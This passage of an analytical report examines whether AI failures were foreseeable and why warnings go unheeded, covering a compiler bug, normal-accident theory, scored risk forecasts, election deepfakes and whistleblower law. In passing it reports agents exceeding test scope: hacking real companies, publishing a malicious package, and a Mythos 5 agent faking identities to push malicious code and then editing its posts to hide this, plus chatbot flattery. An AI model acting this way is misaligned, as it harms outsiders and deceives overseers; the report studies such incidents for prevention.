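Another cause was a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that prepares code for Google's chips. Claude writes by picking each token from the most probable candidates, and the bug sometimes dropped the most probable one. Engineers had seen a similar symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run beforehand and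 whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's usual tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad word.

This is among the least foreseeable of the documented cases. Even so, the engineers had seen the symptom eight months earlier, and they could have kept testing for it on many configurations after they removed the workaround. It is hard to say whether those tests would have caught a fault that disappeared when the engineers looked for it.

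### Is anything unforeseeable in kind?

One can argue that almost no AI failures were unforeseeable, because each belongs to a kind people have known about for years. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes part of this case in Scientific American. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose, so an agent that hacks a real company to pass a hacking test is a new example of an old problem.

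A kind of failure can be defined broadly enough to include anything. "The model may pursue its goal in ways we didn't intend" covers Tay, the false tip and a robot vacuum cleaner that sucks up a sock. An engineer given that warning still doesn't know what to test. Anthropic says some of its case studies of misbehaving agents are meant to provide specific examples, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, so that developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

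A simple way to settle whether a kind of failure was described narrowly enough to count as foresight is to give the description to several engineers who don't know what happened and ask each for a test plan. The description was narrow enough if most of the plans would have caught the failure, and too broad if the plans have nothing in common.

Some precautions work even when nobody has predicted the precise failure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking challenge 122 times in 2026 with internet access deliberately left on. In 10 of those runs, models did things outside the scope of the test. In the worst run, an agent using Mythos 5 invented identities to press a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code, then edited its earlier posts to look innocent. The institute had not anticipated anything so severe, and probably nobody there had listed fake identities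 as a risk.

The institute had no system built for watching the agent live, but its general monitoring picked up odd network traffic, and staff shut the test down within about an hour. A warning that an agent with internet access might do something unapproved to outsiders would have been too vague to predict the deception, but precise enough to justify live monitoring. So being able to foresee the broad kind of failure may be a fair basis for blaming a team that had no barrier or monitor at all, but it is a poor basis for blaming a team that had both and missed one strange fault.

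### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gives a reason to expect some failures that nobody could list beforehand. He calls a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see, and tightly coupled if each event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which several small faults combine, however careful its staff are. He calls such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

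Simple arithmetic supports his argument. A system with 100 parts has 161,700 possible combinations of three parts. At an hour each, checking them all would take one person working full time about 80 years. Large AI systems have many more parts, and their makers change them every week.

Anthropic's compiler bug fits the first half of the theory well, since it needed a particular mix of hardware, settings and earlier repairs. The testing accidents fit less well than they seem to. They also combined several faults: an open connection, a false statement in the instructions, an unreachable target, sometimes an unlucky name, and a model that kept trying. But the runs lasted many hours, so a person or program watching them had plenty of time to intervene. One working barrier would also have stopped every combination, without anybody having to list them. Only the booby-trapped package was tightly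 coupled in Perrow's sense, because strangers' computers began installing it automatically as soon as it was public.

Perrow's theory also can't show that any particular accident was unforeseeable. He developed it from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open, an indicator misled the operators, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake, though at low power and without damage. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that built both reactors, wrote a memo in February 1978 asking it to warn its customers. The operators at Three Mile Island never received the warning. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, therefore questions whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident at all. Dunn's memo named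 the valve, the mistake and the remedy, which weakens the possible defence that it was only one of a great many memos in a reactor company's files.

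## How often warnings about AI come true

Bert Dunn's memo about the reactor valve looks impressive partly because a valve later stuck at Three Mile Island. Investigators usually start from failures and search for earlier warnings, so we learn much more about how many failures had a warning than about how many warnings come true.

Suppose a company's staff write 1,000 warnings over several years, and the company has 60 failures, 50 of which were each predicted by a different warning. Then 5 per cent of the warnings came true, which is the figure a manager needs when a new warning arrives. Someone who starts from the failures instead finds that 83 per cent were predicted, and concludes that the staff have excellent foresight. Hindsight bias strengthens that impression by making the 50 successful warnings look more precise than they were.

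A fairer test is to take a dated list of predicted harms and check every item on it, including the ones everybody has forgotten.

### Scoring a list from 2021

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Most of the group worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and they finished the work in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large collection of published risks, used a later version of the list as its starting point, partly because so many researchers cited it.

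Weidinger and colleagues labelled 11 of the risks "observed" and 10 "anticipated", so only those 10 are forecasts. We say a forecast "occurred" if real cases of the harm are on record by December 2026, and "partly occurred" if the cases fit only part of the description. "Not seen" means we would expect public evidence by now and there is none. "Untestable" means the harm could be common without anyone being able to show it, or the forecast was too vague to check.

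| Forecast | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models correctly infer private facts about people | Untestable | People rarely learn that somebody used such a guess against them |
| Models reveal sensitive or dangerous information | Partly occurred | Models find security flaws, but there is no public case of one working out a state secret |
| Disinformation becomes cheaper and more effective | Partly occurred | It became cheaper, but there is little sign that it persuades more people |
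| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Occurred | Fraud is common in incident records |
| Code for cyber attacks or weapons | Occurred | Models attacked real companies' computers in 2026 |
| Surveillance and censorship | Untestable | Governments that do this seldom disclose their methods |
| Human-like chatbots lead to overreliance or unsafe use | Occurred | People in crisis confided in ChatGPT and relied on its answers |
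| Chatbots exploit users' trust | Partly occurred | Flattery may have kept people talking, but that is not the main harm described |
| More inequality and worse jobs | Untestable | The forecast gave no size or date |
| Damage to creative work as a living | Untestable | Writers can't show which sales they lost to machine-written text |

That makes three forecasts that occurred, three that partly occurred, and four that nobody can test. Several of these scores could reasonably be different.

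Fraud is the clearest successful prediction, but Weidinger and colleagues were thinking of text, such as an email that imitates a relative. They excluded models that combine language with images. Many of the scams on record used faked video, including one that cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars. A strict judge would therefore score the prediction as "partly occurred". *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) describes a newer kind of malware that supports the higher score. The malware uses a language model to read the files on a victim's computer and write a blackmail letter tailored to that person.

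The list's forecast for cyber attacks was that a criminal would ask a model for harmful code. The predicted harm occurred, but the best-documented attacks came from agents taking tests, such as the Claude model that published a malicious package. The same forecast included a model writing the code for an autonomous weapon, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

The forecast about overreliance has held up well. Its example was an anxious user who asks a chatbot for therapy and is told that it is fully qualified. Elsewhere the list describes a suicidal user who gets a truthful answer to a dangerous question when the chatbot should have suggested a helpline. The parents of Adam Raine allege something very similar, and Carlini counts seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 with comparable claims. The forecast was only that people would use chatbots in unsafe ways, so its accuracy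 doesn't depend on what the courts decide about the cause of these deaths.

The item on trust was mainly about chatbots drawing private information out of people, though it also mentioned that they might encourage excessive use. OpenAI employees did report that people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o were more likely to come back daily. A strict judge might still mark the trust item "not seen", and do the same for the item on sensitive information because its main concern was secrets. With all of these changes, the strict count is two forecasts that occurred, two that partly occurred, two not seen and four untestable.

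I counted none of the forecasts as "not seen", but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because they can hardly fail. The forecasts are worded as things that "can" or "may" happen, with no date or probability, and each comes with a note that further analysis is needed to establish how likely it is. The label "anticipated" is also loose. Weidinger and colleagues applied it to disinformation, yet wrote that part of this risk had "already manifested" in fake submissions to public consultations, such as an American one on internet regulation in 2017.

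The other 11 risks all score "occurred", since the harm was already on record in 2021:

- stereotypes and unfair discrimination
- norms that exclude some people
- toxic language
- worse performance for some languages and groups
- leaks of private information
- false information
- material harm from bad advice, for example in medicine or law
- encouragement of unethical or illegal acts
- assistants that reinforce stereotypes of gender or ethnicity
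- environmental costs
- unequal access to the benefits

They show how little a correct description may change, though they don't test foresight. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed publicly reported failures of chatbots in use and found that misinformation was still the most common hazard. It also tested current filters and moderation systems on these cases and found a significant gap in protection. Carlini reports that energy bills have more than doubled for some people who live near data centres. The list didn't mention this cost to households, but it has the same cause as the environmental harm.

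Scoring a list also doesn't account for the failures it left out. This list didn't cover image generators, so it doesn't include the sexualised pictures that Grok posted in January 2026. Weidinger and colleagues also left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, which may be why no item describes an agent breaking into a company on its own initiative.

### What developers and researchers expected

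*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a published retrospective. It compares risks that developers described in their models' documentation on Hugging Face, 967 risks that researchers had proposed in 43 earlier schemes, and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database up to January 2025. For five of the seven types of risk, it gives the type's percentage of the total in each source.

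| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic output (44 per cent) and technical limitations (37 per cent), which together made up about half of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The gap for malicious use is wide among developers but small among researchers, who gave it 17 per cent of their attention compared with its 22 per cent share of incidents. A list of risks also isn't meant to match how often each one happens, since a researcher may write about a rare harm because it would be severe.

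News reports are also a poor measure of slow harms. A rise in inequality caused by AI, for example, isn't a single event that journalists can report, so the low figure for social and economic harm doesn't show that researchers' concerns were unfounded. The 2 per cent figure for overreliance is out of date because most reports about chatbots and delusions came after January 2025.

The developers' figures have another weakness. Of 64,116 model descriptions with a section on risks, about 85 per cent contained nothing substantive in that section, mostly because developers had left the template blank. Many of the rest were copies of one another, and the comparison counts every copy. Some warnings were very vague, such as "makes mistakes". One developer of a video generator listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is too general to help prevent most of the frauds it could cover.

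Rao and colleagues compared types of risk but didn't match dated predictions to later events, and some of the incidents happened before the warnings. Their results therefore show what people paid attention to, but can't be used to measure how often warnings came true.

### GPT-2 and other early alarms

Some researchers have said that a problem they worried about turned out to be minor. Carlini, who now works at Anthropic, spent most of a decade studying how tiny changes to an image can make software mistake a cat for guacamole. He doesn't regret the work, which taught researchers a lot, but concedes that this attack was not something people "really had to be that worried about".

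The best-known early warning about a language model came from OpenAI, the company that made it. In early 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the plan to release larger and larger versions while looking for misuse. In August, OpenAI expected to release the full model within a few months unless its partners' research or malicious use of the second-largest version gave the company a reason not to.

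OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. By then, its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had confirmed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on by itself.

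OpenAI's delay in releasing the full version of GPT-2 explains little of the absence of widespread misuse, though it could in principle have prevented it. The second-largest version had been public since August, and in a Cornell University survey people rated its text 6.72 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.91 for the full model's. Other organisations also released larger models during the delay. Widespread misuse still didn't follow after OpenAI released the full model in November.

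The warning about GPT-2 was almost certainly a false alarm, but as a warning about language models in general it was early. OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as the models' text became more reliable and coherent, and later fraud suggests that this was right.

Acting on a false alarm can still be worthwhile if the precaution does little harm. OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 delayed other researchers' access to the full model by nine months. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field needed practice in handling risky research before the stakes were higher. Both could be right, since OpenAI could have had the practice with less publicity. The publicity may also have made people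 slower to believe the next warning.

### The election deepfakes of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and wrote that AI was amplifying it. Many news outlets predicted a wave of deepfakes in that year's elections. These warnings are easier to test than the 2021 list because they had a deadline.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines every case that the magazine Wired had collected from 2024 elections around the world. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive. Candidates used AI to translate speeches, for example, and a candidate who had lost his voice was open about using a cloned one. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception. Kapoor and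 Narayanan estimate that each deceptive fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

Other counts gave similar results. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 deepfakes from September 2023 onward. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-made fakes. Using a separate database, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of political deepfakes online, even during election periods.

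Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that there would be no such wave, so they had some interest in being right. The lists also depend on what journalists notice, so they surely miss fakes shared in private groups or in less widely spoken languages, as the AI Incident Database at first did in Kosovo. But even if the longer list missed nine deepfakes out of ten, the total would be about 1,330 worldwide, too few to call a wave.

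Counting fakes doesn't measure their effect, because one well-timed recording could matter more than a thousand jokes. In the most famous case, a phone call in January 2024 used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. According to PolitiFact, the street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. There is no good evidence of how many people it kept from voting. PolitiFact also reports that AI did not drive two of the main falsehoods late in the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

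The warnings may have helped keep the year quiet by prompting people to take precautions. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the American election towards the end of the campaign, but this did nothing about fake videos, and a competitor, Perplexity, kept answering. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 criminal charges, which may well have deterred imitators in the United States, where nobody repeated the trick. But those penalties can't explain why India, Indonesia and Bangladesh also had fewer deceptive deepfakes than people had feared.

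The large number of cheap fakes is better evidence that precautions were not the main reason. Many people wanted to deceive voters and did so with ordinary editing software. If limits on AI tools pushed some of them towards that software, the limits changed the method without preventing much deception. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the real constraint is demand, because people mostly believe and share falsehoods that suit their existing views, and there were already enough of those. They add that this may apply best to polarised countries with close races, so it may not hold in every future election.

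I would count the prediction of a flood of deepfakes in 2024 as a false alarm because it overstated the scale, although the kind of harm was real. People had raised similar fears before the 2020 American election, and again in 2023 when Meta released its LLaMA model. Anyone who makes the same prediction again should state how many deepfakes, or how large an effect on voters, would prove it right.

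### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Environmental regulators have argued about false alarms for much longer. Critics of precaution often claim that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which Hansen and Tickner wrote for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report on early warnings, reviewed 88 proposed examples and accepted only four. In many of the others, the risk turned out to be real, scientists had not yet settled the question, or no government had regulated at all.

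The 88 cases were accusations of false alarm that the researchers gathered from critics and the literature, not a sample of all warnings. The result of four in 88 (4.5 per cent) therefore doesn't mean that 95 per cent of warnings are right. The review shows that most of the accusations were weak, but it can't show how many warnings came to nothing without anyone complaining.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier publication of the same count. He welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms, but argued that it used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had shown any harm. The result depends heavily on the unsettled cases. If half of the 84 rejected cases turned out to be needless regulation, the count would rise from 4 to 46, just over half of all the cases.

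The agency also defines a false alarm differently from this report. It counts cases where a government acted and didn't need to, while we count warnings that nobody acted on and that didn't come true. Most warnings about AI have led to no regulation, so they couldn't be false alarms under the agency's definition, however wrong they were. The review is a good reason to check each story of a false alarm before repeating it, but it gives no rate that we can apply to AI.

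### When a flagged concern is worth acting on

Nobody knows how often warnings about AI come true, so this example of what a company faces uses invented numbers. Suppose staff raise 200 concerns before a release, and 2 of them are serious. A review flags 80 per cent of the serious concerns and 10 per cent of the rest.

- Serious concerns flagged: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average.
- Other concerns flagged: 0.1 × 198 = 19.8.
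- Share of flagged concerns that are serious: 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 19.8) = 7.5 per cent.

The review is fairly accurate, but more than nine out of ten flags are false because serious problems are so rare. If the company acts on every flag, it acts 21.4 times to deal with 1.6 serious problems, or about 13 times for each one. Acting on every flag is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a serious problem is more than about 13 times the cost of acting once. This assumes that the action always works. If it works half the time, the harm has to be more than about 27 times the cost.

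Improving the review changes the result, but some improvements help much more than others.

| Review | Concerns flagged | Share that are serious | Harm must exceed cost by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: act on all 200 | 200 | 1% | 100 times |
| Flags 80% of serious concerns, 10% of the rest | 21.4 | 7.5% | 13 times |
| Flags 100% of serious concerns, 10% of the rest | 21.8 | 9% | 11 times |
| Flags 80% of serious concerns, 2% of the rest | 5.6 | 29% | 3.5 times |

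Catching every serious problem prevents more harm but barely changes the odds that a given flag is right. Cutting the false-flag rate from 10 per cent to 2 makes each flag almost four times as likely to be right. It also leaves managers with about 6 flags to consider instead of 21, which matters if overload is one reason they ignore warnings.

A company can get a similar improvement by checking each flag cheaply before deciding whether to act. Suppose a quick test confirms 90 per cent of the serious flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the review's. The test leaves 1.44 serious concerns and 1.98 others, so 42 per cent of the remaining flags are serious. If each test costs a twentieth as much as acting on a flag, the whole process is worthwhile when the harm from a serious concern is only about 3 times the cost of acting. Asking ChatGPT's testers in 2025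 for the replies that bothered them would have been such a check.

The company can also turn a feature off by default, which may cost far less than delaying the whole product. If turning it off costs a tenth as much and works as well, a tenth as much harm is enough to justify it.

But each extra check also dismisses some real problems, so adding one is not always an improvement. In this example, the quick test dismisses an average of 0.16 serious concerns and saves the company about 17 actions. If the harm from missing a serious concern would be more than about 106 times (17 ÷ 0.16) the cost of acting on a flag, the company does better to act on all 21 flags, even though about 20 of them are false.

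## Why warnings go unheeded: the explanations compared

Researchers have offered at least six explanations for ignored warnings. A determined writer can make almost any of them fit after a failure, so it helps to ask what documents we would expect to find if each were true, and which cases it can't explain. For example, a manager may ignore a concern because most concerns come to nothing. That reason can't explain Robodebt, where government lawyers gave a clear answer to a question their colleagues had asked.

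### Signals lost in noise

Wohlstetter (1962) asked in *Pearl Harbor* why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, which had picked up many signs of a coming war. Those signs were spread over several agencies and mixed with others that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. The signs that mattered became easy to pick out only after the attack.

If noise explains a failure, the records from that time should contain many other warnings that looked just as serious. This explanation is most plausible in three cases. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney may have been one of thousands from Microsoft's Indian trials. OpenAI's responders may have seen dozens of harmless alerts before the one on 27 June 2026. Nathan Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before it released the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. But neither company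 has published how many similar warnings it received, so the explanation remains untested in all three cases.

Noise explains little about Tesla or Robodebt. A letter from federal investigators who have just finished examining a death is easy to notice among other messages.

The foreword to Wohlstetter's book instead attributes unheeded warnings to "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for a few familiar dangers. This explanation may fit Bing better. The familiar worry about chatbots in 2022 was false information, so a customer service agent had no obvious place to send a complaint about rudeness.

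The two explanations call for nearly opposite remedies. Reducing noise means having fewer and more accurate alerts, while correcting narrow expectations means looking for more kinds of trouble. OpenAI's decision to extend automated monitoring to training and tests should help with narrow expectations, but it could make the noise worse if many of the new alerts are false.

### Deviations that come to seem normal

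The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but each time the shuttle had returned safely and they had judged the damage acceptable, which made similar damage on the next flight less alarming.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after studying the archives, and later wrote that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

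If people get used to a warning sign, the records should show it recurring and getting a milder response each time. The message boards at OpenAI are a good candidate. Some staff had seen one in late May, and by 27 June they may have regarded it as a quirk. Grok is another candidate, since it had received requests to undress women for months without a scandal, and adding the editor to X may therefore have seemed a small step. Both readings are guesses, because nobody has published how staff rated each sighting.

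Other decisions were too abrupt to be explained by gradual drift. Uber went from two operators per car to one in a single reorganisation. Robodebt partly fits the explanation, because officials had averaged incomes in some cases for years, usually with a person checking, before they removed most of the checks at once.

The usual remedy is to set a limit before anyone has crossed it and to require a written reason for every exception. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after a serious alert is an example. Such rules can still fail. NASA had formally restricted launches because of the seals, but managers waived the restriction flight after flight.

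### Knowledge scattered across groups

The British sociologist Barry Turner read public inquiry reports on disasters, including the 1966 disaster at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger more than two years earlier. *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, reproduces his 1976 list of causes, which includes neglect of outsiders' complaints, difficulties in handling information, and a tendency to play down a danger as it emerges. Turner thought such problems build up unnoticed during an "incubation" period, until some event sets off the disaster.

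If this explanation is right, somebody knew enough to prevent the failure, but the person who could have acted did not. The OpenAI case of late May 2026 fits almost perfectly, since what an internal team saw took weeks to reach the leaders of incident response. At X, safety staff reportedly struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. Gupta's complaint is a clear example of an outsider's warning being neglected.

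Officials can also keep warnings from decision-makers on purpose. They left the lawyers' doubts about Robodebt out of the version of the proposal that the Australian cabinet received, so the cabinet didn't know about them. A shared database wouldn't have helped if officials had left the legal advice out of that too.

Turner's explanation can't account for warnings that reached the right people. Seven executives and lawyers at Uber received Robbie Miller's email, and two OpenAI employees wrote directly to top executives. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) accounts for such cases by separating three obstacles, which are roughly failing to notice a problem (blind spots), failing to accept it (denial of risk), and failing to pass it on or act on it (structures that get in the way). A register of concerns, each with a named person who must deal with it, would help with the third obstacle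 but do little about denial.

### Measured results and unmeasured doubts

The night before the Challenger launch, managers asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the cold. He had too little data to do so, and the launch went ahead.

In April 2025, OpenAI's managers faced a similar choice between good test results and testers who felt that the new model was slightly off, and they trusted the test results. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that work on AI ethics widely gives quantified evidence more authority than people's experience. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products. These workers reported that ethical concerns were hard to quantify in companies that reward staff for improving metrics. They also had trouble getting attention because work was organised around product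 launches, and frequent reorganisations separated them from colleagues they relied on.

If warnings go unheeded mainly for lack of measurement, those with numbers should do better, and sometimes they do. All four warnings that companies acted on came with a concrete demonstration. But Miller's email was full of figures and changed nothing before the crash. In August 2026 OpenAI measured a threefold rise in rule-breaking replies in its self-harm test, but still released the model because a less sensitive trial had found no increase. Companies may therefore give more weight to numbers that favour a release than to numbers against it, which would suggest that incentives matter as much as measurements.

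Turning a doubt into a quick test is still a sensible remedy because it takes little effort. It also helps expose a manager's motive for ignoring a warning. A manager can reasonably dismiss a hunch as weak evidence, but not after refusing to spend a day checking it.

### Staff who can't stop a release

Several research groups have asked technology workers what happens when they raise a concern. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues invited software engineers to describe any ethical concern about a system they had been asked to work on. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The concerns ranged from bugs to a company's whole purpose, and the most common subject was military use, which 17 people mentioned.

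Two concerns raised by the same engineer are especially useful to compare. He once reported a possible error in a simulation of construction cranes. Because there had been several well-known crane accidents, the company was eager to investigate, and it found a data entry mistake. On another project, a client wanted to round the coordinates of properties, which could have wrongly caused some owners to lose their flood insurance. The engineer suggested flagging borderline properties for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

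Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they conflicted with what the organisation wanted. In another interview, a manager agreed that an app shouldn't follow employees everywhere, but rejected a technical fix as too much work. People found it easier to object if they had savings, and harder if they had families to support or visas that depended on their jobs.

Some forceful objections succeeded. An engineer at a hospital software firm refused to release a rushed update and told his manager to discipline or fire him, after which management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. The researchers recruited people who already had a concern, so their results don't measure what share of concerns companies ignore. They also warn that hindsight may have influenced the accounts. Many of the concerns were moral objections rather than predictions that a system would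 fail.

Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI. Their employers mostly reacted to outside pressure instead of looking for problems early, and lacked suitable measures of success for this work. The interviewees wanted, among other changes, the power to veto a product.

A newer survey, *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), is larger but cruder. It covered 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. When asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to spy on citizens, 74 per cent said they would build it and 26 per cent said they would refuse or take the matter higher. Eighty-one per cent thought that the chief executive's or founder's beliefs influenced their products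 a great deal or a fair amount.

The sample wasn't random, and answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what people do when their job is at stake. Since respondents like to look principled, the true share who would comply may be even higher. The survey also covered technology in general rather than AI in particular. Selling and Strimling (2026) note in *Shaping AI from within* that researchers have paid little attention to AI developers as a check on their own industry.

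These studies make it plausible that many warnings go unheeded because the people who give them lack power, and the Uber, OpenAI and xAI cases fit. Miller asked for a smaller fleet but needed someone above him to agree. The staff who reportedly warned X's management about sexual images had no veto either. Retaliation can also discourage others from giving warnings. Widder cites the case of Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation.

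But the power to act on a warning isn't enough if the person who has it is unconvinced. The on-call staff at OpenAI could have recommended stopping the test on 27 June, but they advised against stopping it. Scott Morrison was a government minister when he was advised in a briefing that the Robodebt proposal needed a change in the law.

### Leaders who accept the risk

The most damning explanation is that leaders understand a danger and go ahead for speed or profit. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes this as the "amoral calculator" model, in which people weigh costs and benefits in their own interest and deliberately do wrong or cause harm. Her work on Challenger is a reason not to assume this explanation too quickly. Schedule pressure and broken rules made NASA's managers look like amoral calculators, but in her view they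 believed the launch was safe.

To show that a leader accepted a risk, we need evidence that they believed the risk was real. The OpenAI executives' reported reply to the two employees is the closest we have to such evidence, though they may have answered hastily.

The evidence against Tesla, xAI and Uber is weaker. Tesla argued that drivers, not the company, should decide where Autopilot was suitable, so it disputed the investigators' reasoning and did not concede the danger. Elon Musk's enthusiasm for explicit content shows that xAI wanted such content, but not that he expected millions of sexualised pictures of strangers. Uber denies that it removed the second operator to save money.

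Robodebt suggests a variation that may be more common, in which people avoid learning something they would then have to act on. The department may have done this by not asking its outside lawyers to finalise their draft advice. Officials could then say truthfully that no final advice had found the scheme unlawful.

If leaders are accepting risks that fall on other people, better reporting won't change much. The remedy is to make them pay for more of the harm, through fines and liability, or to require them to get someone else's permission. The need for permission may help explain why Uber changed faster than Tesla.

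### The case for the people who decided

Many of the warnings were hard to act on. The ChatGPT testers, at least in OpenAI's account, didn't say what was wrong. Miller's email arrived five days before the crash, and Uber's records didn't seem to support the accident rate in it. OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 was premature. A company that stopped for every such warning would release very little, and its users would miss out on products they value.

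Waiting for better evidence can also be the right decision. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which returns to Pearl Harbor, treats a warning as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting until more is known. Suppose a company faces a danger that has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and acting costs $1 million. If the company acts today, it prevents all the harm. If it waits three days, it will know whether the danger is real but can prevent only half the harm.

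- Acting now gains 0.2 × harm − $1 million on average.
- Waiting, and acting only if the danger is real, gains 0.2 × (0.5 × harm − $1 million).

Acting now is better if the harm would exceed $8 million. Between $2 million and $8 million, waiting is better. Below $2 million, acting isn't worth the cost even if the danger is confirmed.

If the company can hold the system back while it checks, nobody outside the company is at risk during the three days, and the only downside of waiting is the delay. OpenAI's managers were in this position in April 2025, but in the Uber case the cars were already on the road.

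A company can also release a product to some users, rather than to everyone or no one. In 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology companies, access to its Mythos model, and in June it added another 150 organisations, as Fortune reported. This lets a company learn from real use while limiting who can do harm with the model, though it doesn't protect outsiders from the model's own mistakes.

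People disagree about how much delay is reasonable, and the companies that would be delayed influence the decision. A draft US order from May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. After industry objections, the signed version allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That would have been ample time for a sycophancy test, but perhaps not for studying why hundreds of agents had begun to cooperate.

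The defence is weakest where the delay lasted years, too long to be explained by waiting for a quick test. Tesla had the investigators' recommendations for six years before its recall, and the Australian government had legal advice against averaging for almost five.

### Whistleblower laws

Each of the remedies that companies and governments have tried works on a different part of the route from warning to fix.

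| Remedy | Step it addresses | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Passed on | Lowers the personal cost of reporting |
| Duty to answer | Accepted as serious | Makes the recipient give reasons |
| Disclosure deadline | Acted on | Makes delay public |
| Test that can block a release | Accepted and acted on | Makes stopping the default after a bad result |
| Outside auditor | Noticed, accepted as serious | Adds a reader who doesn't report to the product's managers |

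California's SB 53, signed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees. The final text covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An older state law protects employees in general, but only if they report suspected lawbreaking.

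Most of the warnings in the ChatGPT and Grok cases would fall outside SB 53, because flattery and bikini pictures aren't catastrophic risks. The term means, roughly, a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring might have been covered, depending on their jobs and on how they described the danger.

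Legal protection also depends on who receives the warning. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

The EU's AI Act relies on a 2019 directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law, including contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to think that somebody has broken the rules, so the directive may not protect someone who warns about a chatbot that is dangerous but legal.

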